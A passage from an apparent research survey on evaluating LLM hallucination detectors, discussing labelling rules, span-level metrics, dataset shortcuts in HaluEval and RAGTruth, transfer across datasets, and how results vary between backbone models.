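| 1 | Correct | 2 | 0.1 | Correct |
| 2 | Correct | 4 | 0.2 | Correct |
| 3 | Correct | 20 | 0.5 | Hallucination |
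| 4 | Hallucination | 3 | 0.7 | Correct |
| 5 | Hallucination | 12 | 0.4 | Hallucination |
| 6 | Hallucination | 15 | 0.9 | Hallucination |

With the true labels, the detector orders eight of the nine pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.89, and length orders five correctly, for 0.56. Two of the six word-overlap labels are wrong, which lowers the detector's AUROC to 0.78 and raises length's to a perfect 1.

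Length is the easiest shared cause to find, but Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words might be another, since they can raise a detector's uncertainty score and also reduce the answer's overlap with the reference. A probe trained on ROUGE labels may also score too high, because it can learn the labelling rule's mistakes and then be tested on labels that contain the same mistakes.

Researchers who can choose the labelling rule can pick one that favours their preferred method. When Ielanskyi and colleagues averaged over several LLM judges, perplexity was among the top three methods in 12.5% of their tests. This rose to 44.4% when they picked the rule most favourable to perplexity each time. Doing the same for answer length raised its share from 31% to 56%. They don't show that anyone has done this on purpose, but readers can't check if a paper reports results under only one rule.

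### The case for LLM judges and their errors

LLM judges are the best-supported automatic labelling rule for short factual questions. The evidence includes the 200 answers from Janiak and colleagues and a study by Santilli and colleagues, who collected four human labels for each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In that study, a larger Qwen model acting as judge and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to compare texts, agreed best with the human labels, and neither depended much on answer length. ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer in the right order, came next. Extra words don't lower it, but a model can score well by listing several answers, one of which is right.

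Most authors don't check their automatic labels against human ones. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation. Of the 61 that used automatic labels, only 14 compared them with human labels. LLM judges were the most common choice, in 26 papers, but 19 still used word overlap.

Ilia and Aziz then collected human labels for four backbones' answers to 300 questions and ranked seven detectors by AUROC. They repeated the ranking with automatic labels of varying quality, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall. Poor labels lowered the best detectors' scores most. One of these detectors was P(True), the probability that a backbone gives to its own answer being correct. On ambiguous questions with Llama-3.1-8B, it ranked first with human labels, with an AUROC of 0.79. It averaged 0.73 with good automatic labels (F1 above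 0.7) and 0.42 with bad ones (F1 below 0.3).

Some of this follows from the formula, since a score far above 0.5 can drop more. But independent errors can't raise a score that is already above 0.5, and some scores did rise. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the entropy of the sampled answers ranked last with human labels, at 0.67, but averaged 0.96 and usually ranked first with bad labels.

A judge that agrees well with people can still distort a comparison of detectors. Ilia and Aziz found that labelling rules with F1 between about 0.8 and 0.9 differed clearly in how well they reproduced the human ranking of detectors. A rule's effect on the ranking also depended on which answers it got wrong and what scores the detectors gave those answers. Each setting had only 100 answers, and an AUROC of 0.80 on 100 answers has a standard error of about 0.04 even with equal numbers of correct and incorrect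 answers, so the order of closely matched detectors is uncertain. Still, Ilia and Aziz saw similar patterns when they resampled the questions.

Santilli and colleagues recommend labelling some answers by hand in each new setting and checking whether the automatic labels rank the detectors in the same order. Citing an earlier paper's validation is risky, because the judge may make different errors on another backbone's answers. They also recommend against using the same model as the judge and as part of a detector, since its mistakes could then affect both the label and the score.

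Judges' labels also vary from run to run, and with the prompt and model. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC could reach 0.04. They recommend computing the AUROC separately for several combinations of judge and prompt, then averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation. Averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share.

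The evidence is weaker outside short question answering. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of detecting hallucinations with human labels on ready-made answers from Begin and HaluEval, two benchmarks that cover dialogue and question answering. Of the individual methods, a GPT-4o-mini judge, which the paper calls GPT-4, had the highest average agreement with the labels. Its weighted F1, which averages the F1 for each label in proportion to how common the label is, ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, reached 0.83 on one part of Begin but only 0.49 on HaluEval's dialogues.

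The choice of metric can hide a detector's failure to tell hallucinations from other answers. UniEval's consistency score, converted to yes or no at its best cut-off, flagged all but one of 2,950 answers in one part of Begin. It still had a weighted F1 of 0.75, because 83% of those answers were hallucinations. In another part, flagging nearly everything scored 0.74, above the LLM judge's 0.71.

Kulkarni and colleagues also applied the methods to new answers from 37 language models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. The methods gave conflicting results about whether larger models hallucinate less. On TruthfulQA, the judge's scores improved with model size, while K-BERTScore, a measure of similarity to the source text, tended to get worse. Part of the conflict came from Gemma models, which often declined to answer and so had low similarity but few false statements. Because these answers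 had no human labels, this part of the study can't show which method is right.

*Real-World Summarization* (2025) also found LLM judges unreliable for summarisation, as they marked far too many or far too few errors. Simple word overlap correlated with human judgments at 0.63, often better than more complex methods on unfamiliar data. Word overlap may work better for summaries than for questions with one-word reference answers, where a single extra clause can give a correct answer a low score.

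### One marking, six scores

Some detectors mark the false words within an answer, and their scores depend on how the metric compares the marked stretches of text, or spans, with an annotator's. Suppose an annotator marks "born in Vienna in 1902" as false and a detector marks only "1902". An exact-match metric gives the detector 0 because the boundaries differ. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of characters both marked by the number either marked, which gives 4/22, or 0.18. Character F1 gives 0.31. Belikova and Rykov propose Span Coverage F1, which gives full credit if the detector's span lies inside the annotator's, so the score is 1.

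They compared six such metrics on 154 English answers from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset that keeps each annotator's markings separate. They treated one annotator's markings as a detector's output and scored them against two references built from the other annotators' markings. One reference contained only the characters that a majority of the others had marked, and the second contained every character that any of them had marked. DetEval-1D and CLEval-1D, which are adapted from metrics for finding text in images, give credit when one span matches several.

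| Metric | Majority as reference | Any annotator as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| Character IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 |
| DetEval-1D | 0.574 | 0.239 |
| CLEval-1D | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

With the wider reference, the same human markings score from 0.07 to 0.75, depending on the metric. Switching to this reference lowers five of the metrics but raises the sixth, because a span is more likely to fit inside a wider reference. Annotators often disagree about how wide a span should be. In 22% of the pairs where two annotators marked different text, they marked the same number of spans, and one annotator's spans lay inside the other's.

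Span Coverage F1 can be perfect even when a detector's markings cover very little of the reference spans. Belikova and Rykov tested this by reducing each marking to a single character inside each reference span, about 3% of the marked text on average. Span Coverage F1 was still perfect, while character IoU was 0.03. They therefore recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 together with a metric that measures overlap.

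The scores in the table also give a rough idea of what a detector could achieve. A typical annotator gets a character F1 of only 0.65 against the majority of the other annotators, so a detector that scores 0.65 on these answers would be about as close to the consensus. On exact span F1, a detector would need only 0.29 to match the annotator.

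## Can the test data produce a high score without any detection of hallucination?

Yes. If the false answers in a dataset differ from the correct ones in length, style or topic, a detector can reach a high AUROC by detecting that difference. This can happen even when every label is right.

### Who wrote the answers

In teacher forcing, the backbone reads an answer written in advance. This makes little difference if the backbone generated that answer, because its hidden state at each token depends only on the text up to that point. Replaying the same prompt and answer therefore gives the same hidden states, apart from rounding.

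It matters much more when the backbone did not generate the answer. The hidden states then show how the backbone processes text from another source, and the false answer may be one it would never have produced. Even if another model made the mistake naturally, as in RAGTruth, a score such as perplexity measures how improbable the answer is under the backbone, which may have learned the fact that the other model lacked.

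A detector might do well on the question-answering part of *HaluEval* (2023) just by flagging full sentences. The correct answers come from HotpotQA, an older dataset whose reference answers are usually a few words long. For the false answers, *HaluEval* had ChatGPT generate candidates in two ways and kept the ones that were hardest to spot. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) reprints one of these, a full sentence that places two New York skyscrapers in Albany. *HaluEval* also warns that the quality of the false answers depends on how well ChatGPT followed complicated instructions.

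Ravi and colleagues also built their own benchmark, HaluBench, from six sources. It has 10,000 items from HaluEval, 900 from RAGTruth and 1,000 each from four question-answering datasets. For half the items from those four datasets, GPT-4o subtly changed the reference answer to make it wrong. For a question about which football team kicked the longest field goal, the false answer is "Rams". Changes like this leave the length almost the same, so length reveals less about which answers are false than it does with HaluEval's sentences. But HaluEval makes up about two thirds of HaluBench.

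*LUMINA* (2025) lists the six models that wrote RAGTruth's answers: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama-2. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) groups HaluBench with datasets whose false answers were written by a language model instructed to produce them, and RAGTruth with datasets of natural model output. Researchers who test a newer backbone on either dataset with its published labels are running it on answers it did not generate.

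### A control that sees only the text

A large study from May 2026 tried to measure how much of a detector's score the text alone could explain. It tested 22 methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B as the main backbone, and ran a few of the methods on eleven other backbones. It also introduced a probe called DRIFT, which reads how the hidden states change between four of the upper layers.

The paper's control, TxTemb, scores answers by text similarity, without using the backbone's hidden states or probabilities. It reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. The table gives its scores alongside those of five detectors. MedHallu and Legal contain medical and legal questions, PRISM is another probe, and "activation variance" is one of the paper's own simpler methods.

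| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text control | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | – | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| PRISM | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

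The paper treats a detector's score as suspect if it is less than 0.05 above the control's, which is a sensible warning sign. Hidden states are computed from the text, so a probe can learn any pattern in the text that separates the two groups of answers. If a method that doesn't use hidden states scores 0.98, a probe's score of 0.96 is not evidence that the backbone's hidden states contain any sign of its errors.

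But the control can't prove that DRIFT uses the same pattern, since two methods can have the same AUROC and rank different pairs correctly. A large lead over the control rules out one kind of text similarity as the full explanation, but a probe could still be responding to answer length or prompt format.

A more direct test ran DRIFT on answers that Llama-3.3-70B itself wrote to the HaluEval questions. AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. The paper attributes most of the higher score to how the dataset was made. The drop suggests that a HaluEval score is a poor guide to how well a probe will do on live answers. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the text pattern, because new answers also need new labels and contain a different share of hallucinations, and natural mistakes may be harder to detect than ones ChatGPT was asked to write.

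The table also shows that detectors don't always exploit a pattern in the data. HaloScope scores 0.50 on HaluEval, where text similarity scores nearly perfectly. Li and colleagues collected the original settings of ten detectors, and only ICR Probe had used HaluEval, so HaloScope's published scores can't be due to that dataset. The May 2026 study's broader claim, that flaws like this explain much of the field's reported progress, therefore goes further than its evidence. The low scores of the older detectors also depend on how some of them were rewritten for the study.

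### Errors in the study

The study is inconsistent enough that its individual scores need to be treated with caution. Its conclusion gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for all methods on RAGTruth and treats 0.57 as a ceiling for live detection, but its main table lists activation variance at 0.78 and PRISM at 0.39.

DRIFT's own scores change from table to table. The last column below gives the results for training and testing on the same dataset, taken from an experiment on transfer between datasets.

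| Dataset | Main table | Table of verified scores | Transfer table |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| MedHallu | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.73 | – | 0.60 |
| HaluBench | 0.91 | 0.915 | 0.80 |

Different training splits might explain a small difference, but not the gap between 0.55 and 0.89. HaluEval's 0.64 in the transfer table is close to the 0.62 from the live rerun, so the 0.64 may also come from live answers, although the dataset is marked as teacher-forced.

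The paper labels TruthfulQA as teacher-forced in the transfer table but as one of two live-generation datasets in an appendix. It also applies its warning rule inconsistently. DRIFT beats the control by only 0.04 on TruthfulQA, which is below the rule's threshold, yet the paper counts this as a verified result. Another of the paper's methods scores 1.00 on MedHallu, 0.29 above the control, and the paper marks that score as an artefact. The table of verified scores lists this 0.29 gap with the wrong sign.

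The abstract describes near-perfect detection from text on datasets that put the answer in the prompt. This is true of HaluEval, but the control scores only 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The conclusion says that teacher forcing raises AUROC by up to 0.43. That figure matches the difference on MedHallu between a combination of four methods (0.979) and DRIFT alone (0.548), both tested under the same conditions.

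Classifying RAGTruth and HaluBench as live is a more basic problem. Llama-3.3-70B came out after both datasets, so it can't have written any of their original answers. A live test would need new answers and labels. With the published labels, the scores of about 0.91 for DRIFT and SAPLMA on HaluBench show that probes can separate correct answers from false ones that people and other models wrote. Two thirds of those items come from HaluEval, which the paper gives no weight in its conclusions because of HaluEval's text pattern.

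The low scores on RAGTruth are also hard to interpret because the probes may have read only the prompt. According to the paper, no answer text is present there for a detector to exploit. If the probes read only the prompt, they had to give the same score to all six answers to that prompt, even when annotators had marked some as false and others as correct. A score near 0.5 would then be weak evidence about whether hidden states reveal a mistake while the backbone is making it.

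A high HaluEval score shouldn't count as evidence that a detector catches a backbone's own errors. The control's score on HaluEval is consistent across the tables, and the way the dataset was built plausibly explains it. The rerun with live answers also supports this conclusion, though the size of the drop is uncertain. The supposed ceiling of 0.57 and the ranking of detectors on "live" data are not well supported.

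### Task type as a detector

RAGTruth avoids HaluEval's problem because the same models wrote both its correct and its false answers. But *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found a different shortcut in the dataset while re-examining a detector called ReDeEP.

ReDeEP is meant for answers that should rely on a supplied document. It measures how strongly the backbone's text-copying attention heads attend to the document and how much the layers that hold learned knowledge change the backbone's prediction. Low attention to the document and large changes from learned knowledge both raise the hallucination score. One version computes these signals for each token and another for each chunk of text.

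RAGTruth mixes three tasks: answering questions, summarising news and describing a business from structured data (data-to-text). Data-to-text produces far more errors than the other two. In one example, Llama-2-7B's description mentions free WiFi at a restaurant listed as having none. Over the whole dataset, annotators found hallucinations in 86% of that model's data-to-text answers, compared with 52% for questions and 46% for summaries.

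Dubanowska and colleagues tried a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and no others, regardless of what the answer says. They compared its AUROC with the scores in the ReDeEP paper, which also gives results for SAPLMA and the semantic entropy probe.

| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task rule | 0.712 | 0.809 | 0.728 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.714 | 0.809 | 0.700 |
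| SAPLMA | 0.704 | 0.803 | 0.709 |
| ReDeEP, by token | 0.733 | 0.818 | 0.752 |
| ReDeEP, by chunk | 0.746 | 0.824 | 0.729 |

The best version of ReDeEP beats the rule by 1.5 to 3.4 points. Another table in the paper lists the rule at 0.708 for Llama-3-8B, which would make the lead on that model 4.4 points. The rule matches or beats SAPLMA and the semantic entropy probe on all three backbones, to within 0.2 points.

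The rule's score for Llama-2-7B is easy to reproduce. The test set has 150 answers per task, and the published precision and recall figures imply that 123 data-to-text answers, 52 answers to questions and 51 summaries contain hallucinations. The rule flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers, a true positive rate of 54.4%, and 27 of the 224 correct ones, a false positive rate of 12.1%. For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC is (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2, which gives (1 + 0.544 − 0.121) / 2 = 0.712.

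ReDeEP scores much lower within a single task, where the task rule is useless, than it does overall. With Llama-2-7B, its token version has an AUROC of 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text, where it is worse than guessing. Its overall AUROC of 0.73 is higher than all three because most of the pairs used to compute it combine answers from different tasks. By the counts above, only 27% of pairs come from the same task. ReDeEP orders about 55% of those correctly and about 80% of the others, compared with 50% and 79% for the task rule.

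None of this proves that ReDeEP works by recognising the task, but the information it would need to do so is easily available. The data-to-text prompts contain JSON, and a simple probe that Dubanowska and colleagues trained on Llama-2-7B's last layer identified those prompts perfectly.

They attribute the problem to later papers that combine RAGTruth's tasks into a single score, not to RAGTruth itself, which reported results separately for each task. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* argues more broadly that part of many detectors' reported performance comes from the question alone, and that this part doesn't carry over to new domains.

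Combining answers from several writers creates a similar shortcut. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses 5,767 RAGTruth answers to 989 questions, and the share with hallucinations ranges from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. Dubanowska and colleagues report rates for all six writers, with a similar range. A detector that could recognise the writer could score each answer with that writer's average hallucination rate. With equal numbers of answers from each writer, those rates imply that it would reach an AUROC of 0.73 on the question-answering part without checking any facts. Reporting results separately for each writer would remove this advantage, just as reporting them for each task removes the advantage from combining tasks.

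### Do detectors transfer to other datasets?

A detector that relies on a quirk of one dataset should do badly on another. Dubanowska and colleagues tested this in several ways and found that performance outside the original data was close to random.

Their clearest result is that ReDeEP's score can depend on which dataset its settings were tuned for. ReDeEP needs no training labels in the usual sense, but the ReDeEP paper tunes its settings separately for each dataset. With Llama-3-8B on Dolly, another set of answers based on documents, ReDeEP has an AUROC of 0.62 with settings tuned for Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned for RAGTruth. The loss is smaller on RAGTruth, where switching to Dolly's settings lowers the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.72.

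They also trained classifiers on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, where the backbones wrote new answers and Llama-3-70B judged them. For Llama-2-7B, logistic regression scored 0.51, a random forest 0.50 and SAPLMA 0.55. When they trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth, logistic regression scored 0.45 and the random forest 0.48.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because some of the AUROCs seem to come from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. One example is the AUROC for a classifier that reads features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into many separate features. On RAGTruth's questions, the classifier's precision and recall imply that it flagged 41 of 52 hallucinated answers and 36 of 98 correct ones, leaving 62 correct answers unflagged. An AUROC calculated from these decisions would be the average of 41/52 and 62/98, which is 0.711,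 the same as the AUROC in the paper. When the researchers trained this classifier on SQuAD and tested it on RAGTruth, it flagged every answer, which gives an AUROC of 0.5 by this calculation however well its scores rank the answers. The figures for logistic regression and the random forest mostly fit the same calculation.

The failures in these tests may therefore have come from the threshold. A threshold that suits one dataset can put nearly every answer from another on the same side, even if the scores still rank hallucinations above correct answers more often than not. AUROC is supposed to avoid this problem, and recomputing it from the classifiers' scores would show whether the threshold was at fault.

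ReDeEP's AUROC on SQuAD with Llama-2-7B is 0.516 in both the transfer test and the ordinary test, so its low score doesn't show a failure to transfer either. SAPLMA even scored higher on data-to-text when trained on RAGTruth's summaries (0.65) than when trained on data-to-text itself (0.53).

The move from RAGTruth to SQuAD also changes the labels, from human annotations of unsupported text to an LLM judge's comparison with a reference answer. A detector could lose accuracy on SQuAD because it learned a quirk of RAGTruth, or because the SQuAD labels are based on a different definition of hallucination.

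The May 2026 study also ran a transfer test. DRIFT trained on HaluEval scored 0.73 on HaluBench, while no other combination of two different datasets scored above about 0.60. The study describes the two datasets as the same type, although its own table marks HaluEval as teacher-forced and HaluBench as live. A simpler explanation is that the high score probably comes from data the two datasets share.

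Despite the problems with their AUROCs, Dubanowska and colleagues' rules for future work are useful. They want authors to:

- start from a precise definition of a hallucination
- compare a new detector with simple rules based on features of the training set
- compare it with simple linear probes
- train or tune it on one dataset and test it on another, even if it needs no labels
- check that a supposed signal of truth behaves logically, for example when a statement is negated
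- try to mark which part of an answer is false.

Comparing detectors with simple rules takes little effort and would have exposed the task shortcut in RAGTruth immediately. The researchers' own linear probes show why the next rule matters. With Llama-2-7B, logistic regression scored 0.69 on questions, 0.66 on data-to-text and 0.64 on summaries, ahead of ReDeEP on all three. These scores are for the best layer and may be too high if the researchers chose that layer on the test set.

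Testing on a second dataset is most important when a paper presents its detector as general. A company that wants to check summaries of its own documents may not care whether its detector works on trivia questions, but it should still test the detector on new documents of the same kind.

Choosing a better benchmark won't remove the need for these checks. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues listed properties that a hallucination detection benchmark should have and found no existing benchmark that has them all.

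### Misleading patterns in the backbone's training data

The shortcuts in HaluEval and RAGTruth raise scores by making false answers easier to pick out. Patterns in a backbone's training data can instead make its false answers look like true ones. For example, if most people in the training data with surnames ending in "kov" were born in Russia, a model may confidently give a Russian birthplace for someone with such a surname who was born elsewhere.

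Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested this on 20,000 invented profiles so that they could control the strength of the pattern. Each profile had six facts, such as birth city, university and employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the fact, and otherwise they drew it at random. The surname is therefore useless for predicting the fact at ρ = 0 and usually predicts it at ρ = 0.9. They trained small language models on half of the profiles, each written in 50 different ways, and held out others for testing.

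Wang and colleagues then tried five kinds of detector, including perplexity, two entropy scores and a linear probe. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but their AUROCs fell sharply as ρ rose. The same happened when they further trained an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on the invented facts. Teaching models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective as ρ rose, and larger models, up to a billion parameters, did no better.

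They tested whether this happens with real facts using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. No one knows ρ for real training data, so they estimated the strength of an association from Wikipedia. For the entities in a question and those in the model's most common answer, they divided the number of articles that mention both by the number that mention either. They sorted the questions into five groups by this ratio. With GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, every detector got worse as the association grew stronger, and most were barely better than guessing in the group with the strongest associations. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 also gave more confident and more consistent answers when the association was stronger.

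The invented profiles are better evidence than the SimpleQA groups that the pattern itself causes the drop, because only ρ changed. The SimpleQA groups may differ in other ways, such as how obscure the questions are. Higher confidence on strongly associated answers may also be partly justified if more of those answers are correct.

Wang and colleagues add a mathematical model of the problem. Each data point has a label of +1 or −1. In one region, containing roughly a share ρ of all points, the location predicts the label correctly 99% of the time. Elsewhere the label is a coin flip. A learner f fits every training point exactly, and its confidence at a point x is the size of its output, |f(x)|. A detector calls an output a hallucination if |f(x)| is below a threshold τ.

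The average label in the predictable region has magnitude 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Wang and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions and with enough data, the learner's confidence at new points is about 0.98 in this region and about zero elsewhere. Any fixed threshold below 0.98 therefore flags guesses about new points in the coin-flip region but misses those in the predictable region.

In this model, however, a "hallucination" is a confident output about a point the learner hasn't seen, whether or not the output is correct. In the predictable region, such a guess is right 99% of the time. The theorem shows that confidence can't separate remembered facts from good guesses there. Confidence also can't identify the 1% of guesses that are wrong, since they are made with the same confidence as the rest. But a detector that accepted every guess in that region would make few mistakes.

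For comparisons between papers, the experiments matter more than the theorem. A confidence-based detector will get a lower AUROC on a test set with many questions where the obvious association is wrong than on a test set with few, even if the backbone, labelling rule and code are the same.

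## Do results carry over from one backbone model to another?

Results partly carry over. In OpenHalDet, which runs the same detectors on several backbones, the strongest detectors on one backbone are mostly strong on the others too. But a detector's score can differ by more than 10 points between backbones, and some pairs of detectors reverse order.

### Four backbones under one protocol

Li and colleagues built OpenHalDet from 17 datasets. Eight test question answering, and the rest cover summaries, mathematics, science problems, code, tool use, multilingual reading comprehension and answers based on retrieved documents. They ran 16 detectors on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and repeated the tests on seven of the datasets with Llama-3.3-70B.

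For each question, the backbone writes one answer to be judged and five more for the detectors that need samples. GPT-4o-mini labels the judged answer. All the detectors score the same answers, and their scores are checked against the same labels, so differences between detectors on one backbone can't come from the prompts, answers or labels, though they can come from how Li and colleagues adapted some of the code.

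The table shows the average AUROC of eight detectors over the eight question-answering datasets. Self-evaluation is OpenHalDet's version of P(True), in which the backbone grades its own answer. PRISM is a probe trained on hidden states from a prompt containing a question about truth.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
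| Self-evaluation | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| SelfCheckGPT (text similarity) | 0.729 | 0.712 | 0.621 | 0.603 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.729 |
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |
| MIND | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.754 | 0.783 |
| PRISM | 0.820 | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.710 |

Perplexity beats self-evaluation by 4.4 and 2.8 points on the two Llama models but loses by 10.2 and 6.7 points on the two Qwen3 models. On Qwen3-8B, self-evaluation scores 0.969 on HotpotQA, which has a very small test split. Without HotpotQA, self-evaluation still leads on that model, with an average of 0.740 against 0.686 for perplexity.

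On Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of perplexity's lead comes from one multiple-choice dataset, ARC-Challenge. Without that dataset, the two detectors score almost the same (0.709 and 0.707). On Llama-3.3-70B, they tie at 0.748 over the five question-answering datasets that Li and colleagues ran. These results therefore don't show that perplexity suits Llama models in general.

The semantic entropy probe's rank changes even more, from third on Llama-3.1-8B to twelfth on Llama-3.2-3B, though both backbones come from the same family. The ranking has 17 entries, two of which are for SelfCheckGPT.

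The overall ranking of methods varies less between backbones than these examples suggest. Rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For rankings based on the question-answering averages, it ranges from 0.54, between Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-14B, to 0.88, between the two Qwen3 models. SAPLMA, MIND and PRISM are in the top five on every backbone. A researcher could reasonably expect a trained probe of this kind to be a strong baseline on a new model, but couldn't predict which one would be strongest.

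Some of OpenHalDet's scores are poor evidence about backbones. HaloScope's published AUROCs for the two Llama models are identical on nine of the 17 datasets, which is very unlikely if the models wrote different answers. On Qwen3-8B, LN-entropy matches perplexity on 13 datasets, probably because the code uses the judged answer's token probabilities when the samples' token probabilities are missing. Li and colleagues also use the test labels to choose the direction of each score, so no AUROC in their tables is below 0.5, and a detector that ranked answers backwards on a new backbone would still appear to beat guessing.

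Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, report a larger reversal. They tested four detectors on TriviaQA with compressed versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. Semantic entropy ranked last on Llama and first on Qwen, and the rank correlation between the two models was −0.80. But out of 200 answers per model, their labelling rule accepted only 12 from Llama and 5 from Qwen, and the detectors' confidence intervals overlap heavily. Two unrelated rankings of four detectors would also disagree at least this much one time in six.

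### A gap created by the backbone

OpenHalDet's scores show how a copied baseline can mislead. Suppose perplexity were a new method, and its author tested it on Llama-3.1-8B and got 0.760. The author compares this with the semantic entropy probe's score of 0.648, copied from a paper that used Qwen3-8B. The questions, prompts, judge and code are all the same, and the new method seems to win by 11 points.

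On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe would have scored 0.810, 5 points higher than the new method. The 16-point swing comes entirely from changing the probe's backbone.

Testing both methods on one backbone fixes this, but the gap between them may differ on other backbones. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) compared an ordinary linear probe with PEP, which also trains a few extra vectors and inserts them into the backbone's input. On TriviaQA, the linear probe scored about the same on three sizes of Qwen3, while PEP improved with size.

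| Backbone | Linear probe | PEP | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.766 | 0.793 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.762 | 0.856 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.755 | 0.868 | 11.3 |

All three gaps are fair comparisons, yet the largest is four times the smallest.

### Why a new backbone changes the scores

Results can change with the backbone, most obviously because a new model gives different answers and makes different mistakes. A weak model may get easy questions wrong and give a different answer each time, which suits detectors that look for disagreement between samples. A larger share of a stronger model's mistakes may be confident and consistent, and those detectors miss such mistakes.

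The number of mistakes matters less for AUROC than for other metrics. If the scores of false answers and of correct answers keep the same distributions, AUROC doesn't change with the error rate, but precision does. For example, a detector that flags 80% of false answers and 20% of correct ones has a precision of 0.80 when half the answers are false. When a tenth are false, its precision falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 0.31.

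A low error rate in the backbone model can hurt a trained detector by leaving it few false answers to learn from. With 1,000 answers, a 5% error rate and 60% of the data used for training, a probe would have only 30 hallucinations to train on.

Backbones also differ in how often they decline to answer. OpenHalDet leaves abstentions out of its scores, so the scores for a backbone that declines the hardest questions don't cover those questions, while the scores for a backbone that answers them do.

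Answer length affects perplexity because perplexity averages over tokens. Suppose a backbone gives a wrong date a probability of 0.1. If the date is a one-token answer, the score is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. If it's part of a ten-token sentence whose other tokens each have a probability close to 1, the score is about 0.23. A backbone that writes longer answers can therefore score lower even when it gives the date the same probability.

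Calibration, meaning how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right, also varies between models. Overconfidence alone need not lower AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. AUROC drops when a model gives wrong answers almost the same probabilities as right ones. This might explain why perplexity does worse on Qwen3, but Li and colleagues didn't test it.

Probes have a further problem because the best layer differs between models. In Mrykhin and Malykh's tests, the median best layer for reading a finished answer was 25 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and 57 of 64 in Qwen3-32B. The same layer number can also mean a different relative depth. Layer 16 is halfway up the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B but a fifth of the way up the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, May 2026), which introduced DRIFT, tested a single-layer version of DRIFT on the 70B model.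 On TruthfulQA, this version scored 0.611 at layer 16 and 0.718 at layer 64.

### Separating the answers from the signal

These causes fall into two groups. A new backbone changes the answers that a detector judges and the probabilities or hidden states that it reads, and an ordinary rerun changes both at once.

Teacher forcing can separate them, because one model can read what another wrote. Let A(w, r) be a detector's AUROC when model w writes the answers and model r reads them. Moving from backbone 1 to backbone 2 changes the score by

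A(2,2) − A(1,1) = [A(1,2) − A(1,1)] + [A(2,2) − A(1,2)].

The first bracket keeps the answers fixed and changes the reader. The second keeps the reader and changes the answers. Here is an invented example:

| | Read by model 1 | Read by model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by model 1 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Written by model 2 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The total change is −8 points. By the formula, the new reader accounts for −4 and the new answers for −4. But if the answers change first, they account for −12 and the new reader for +4. The split depends on the order because each model in this example has an advantage on its own answers, so a study should report all four scores.

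When every model reads the same fixed answers, the labels stay the same too. Researchers need to train a separate probe for each model that reads them, using the same training answers, and choose the probe's layer again each time. This method suits perplexity and probes, but not SelfCheckGPT or semantic entropy, which depend on the model's own samples.

### The same answers with different readers

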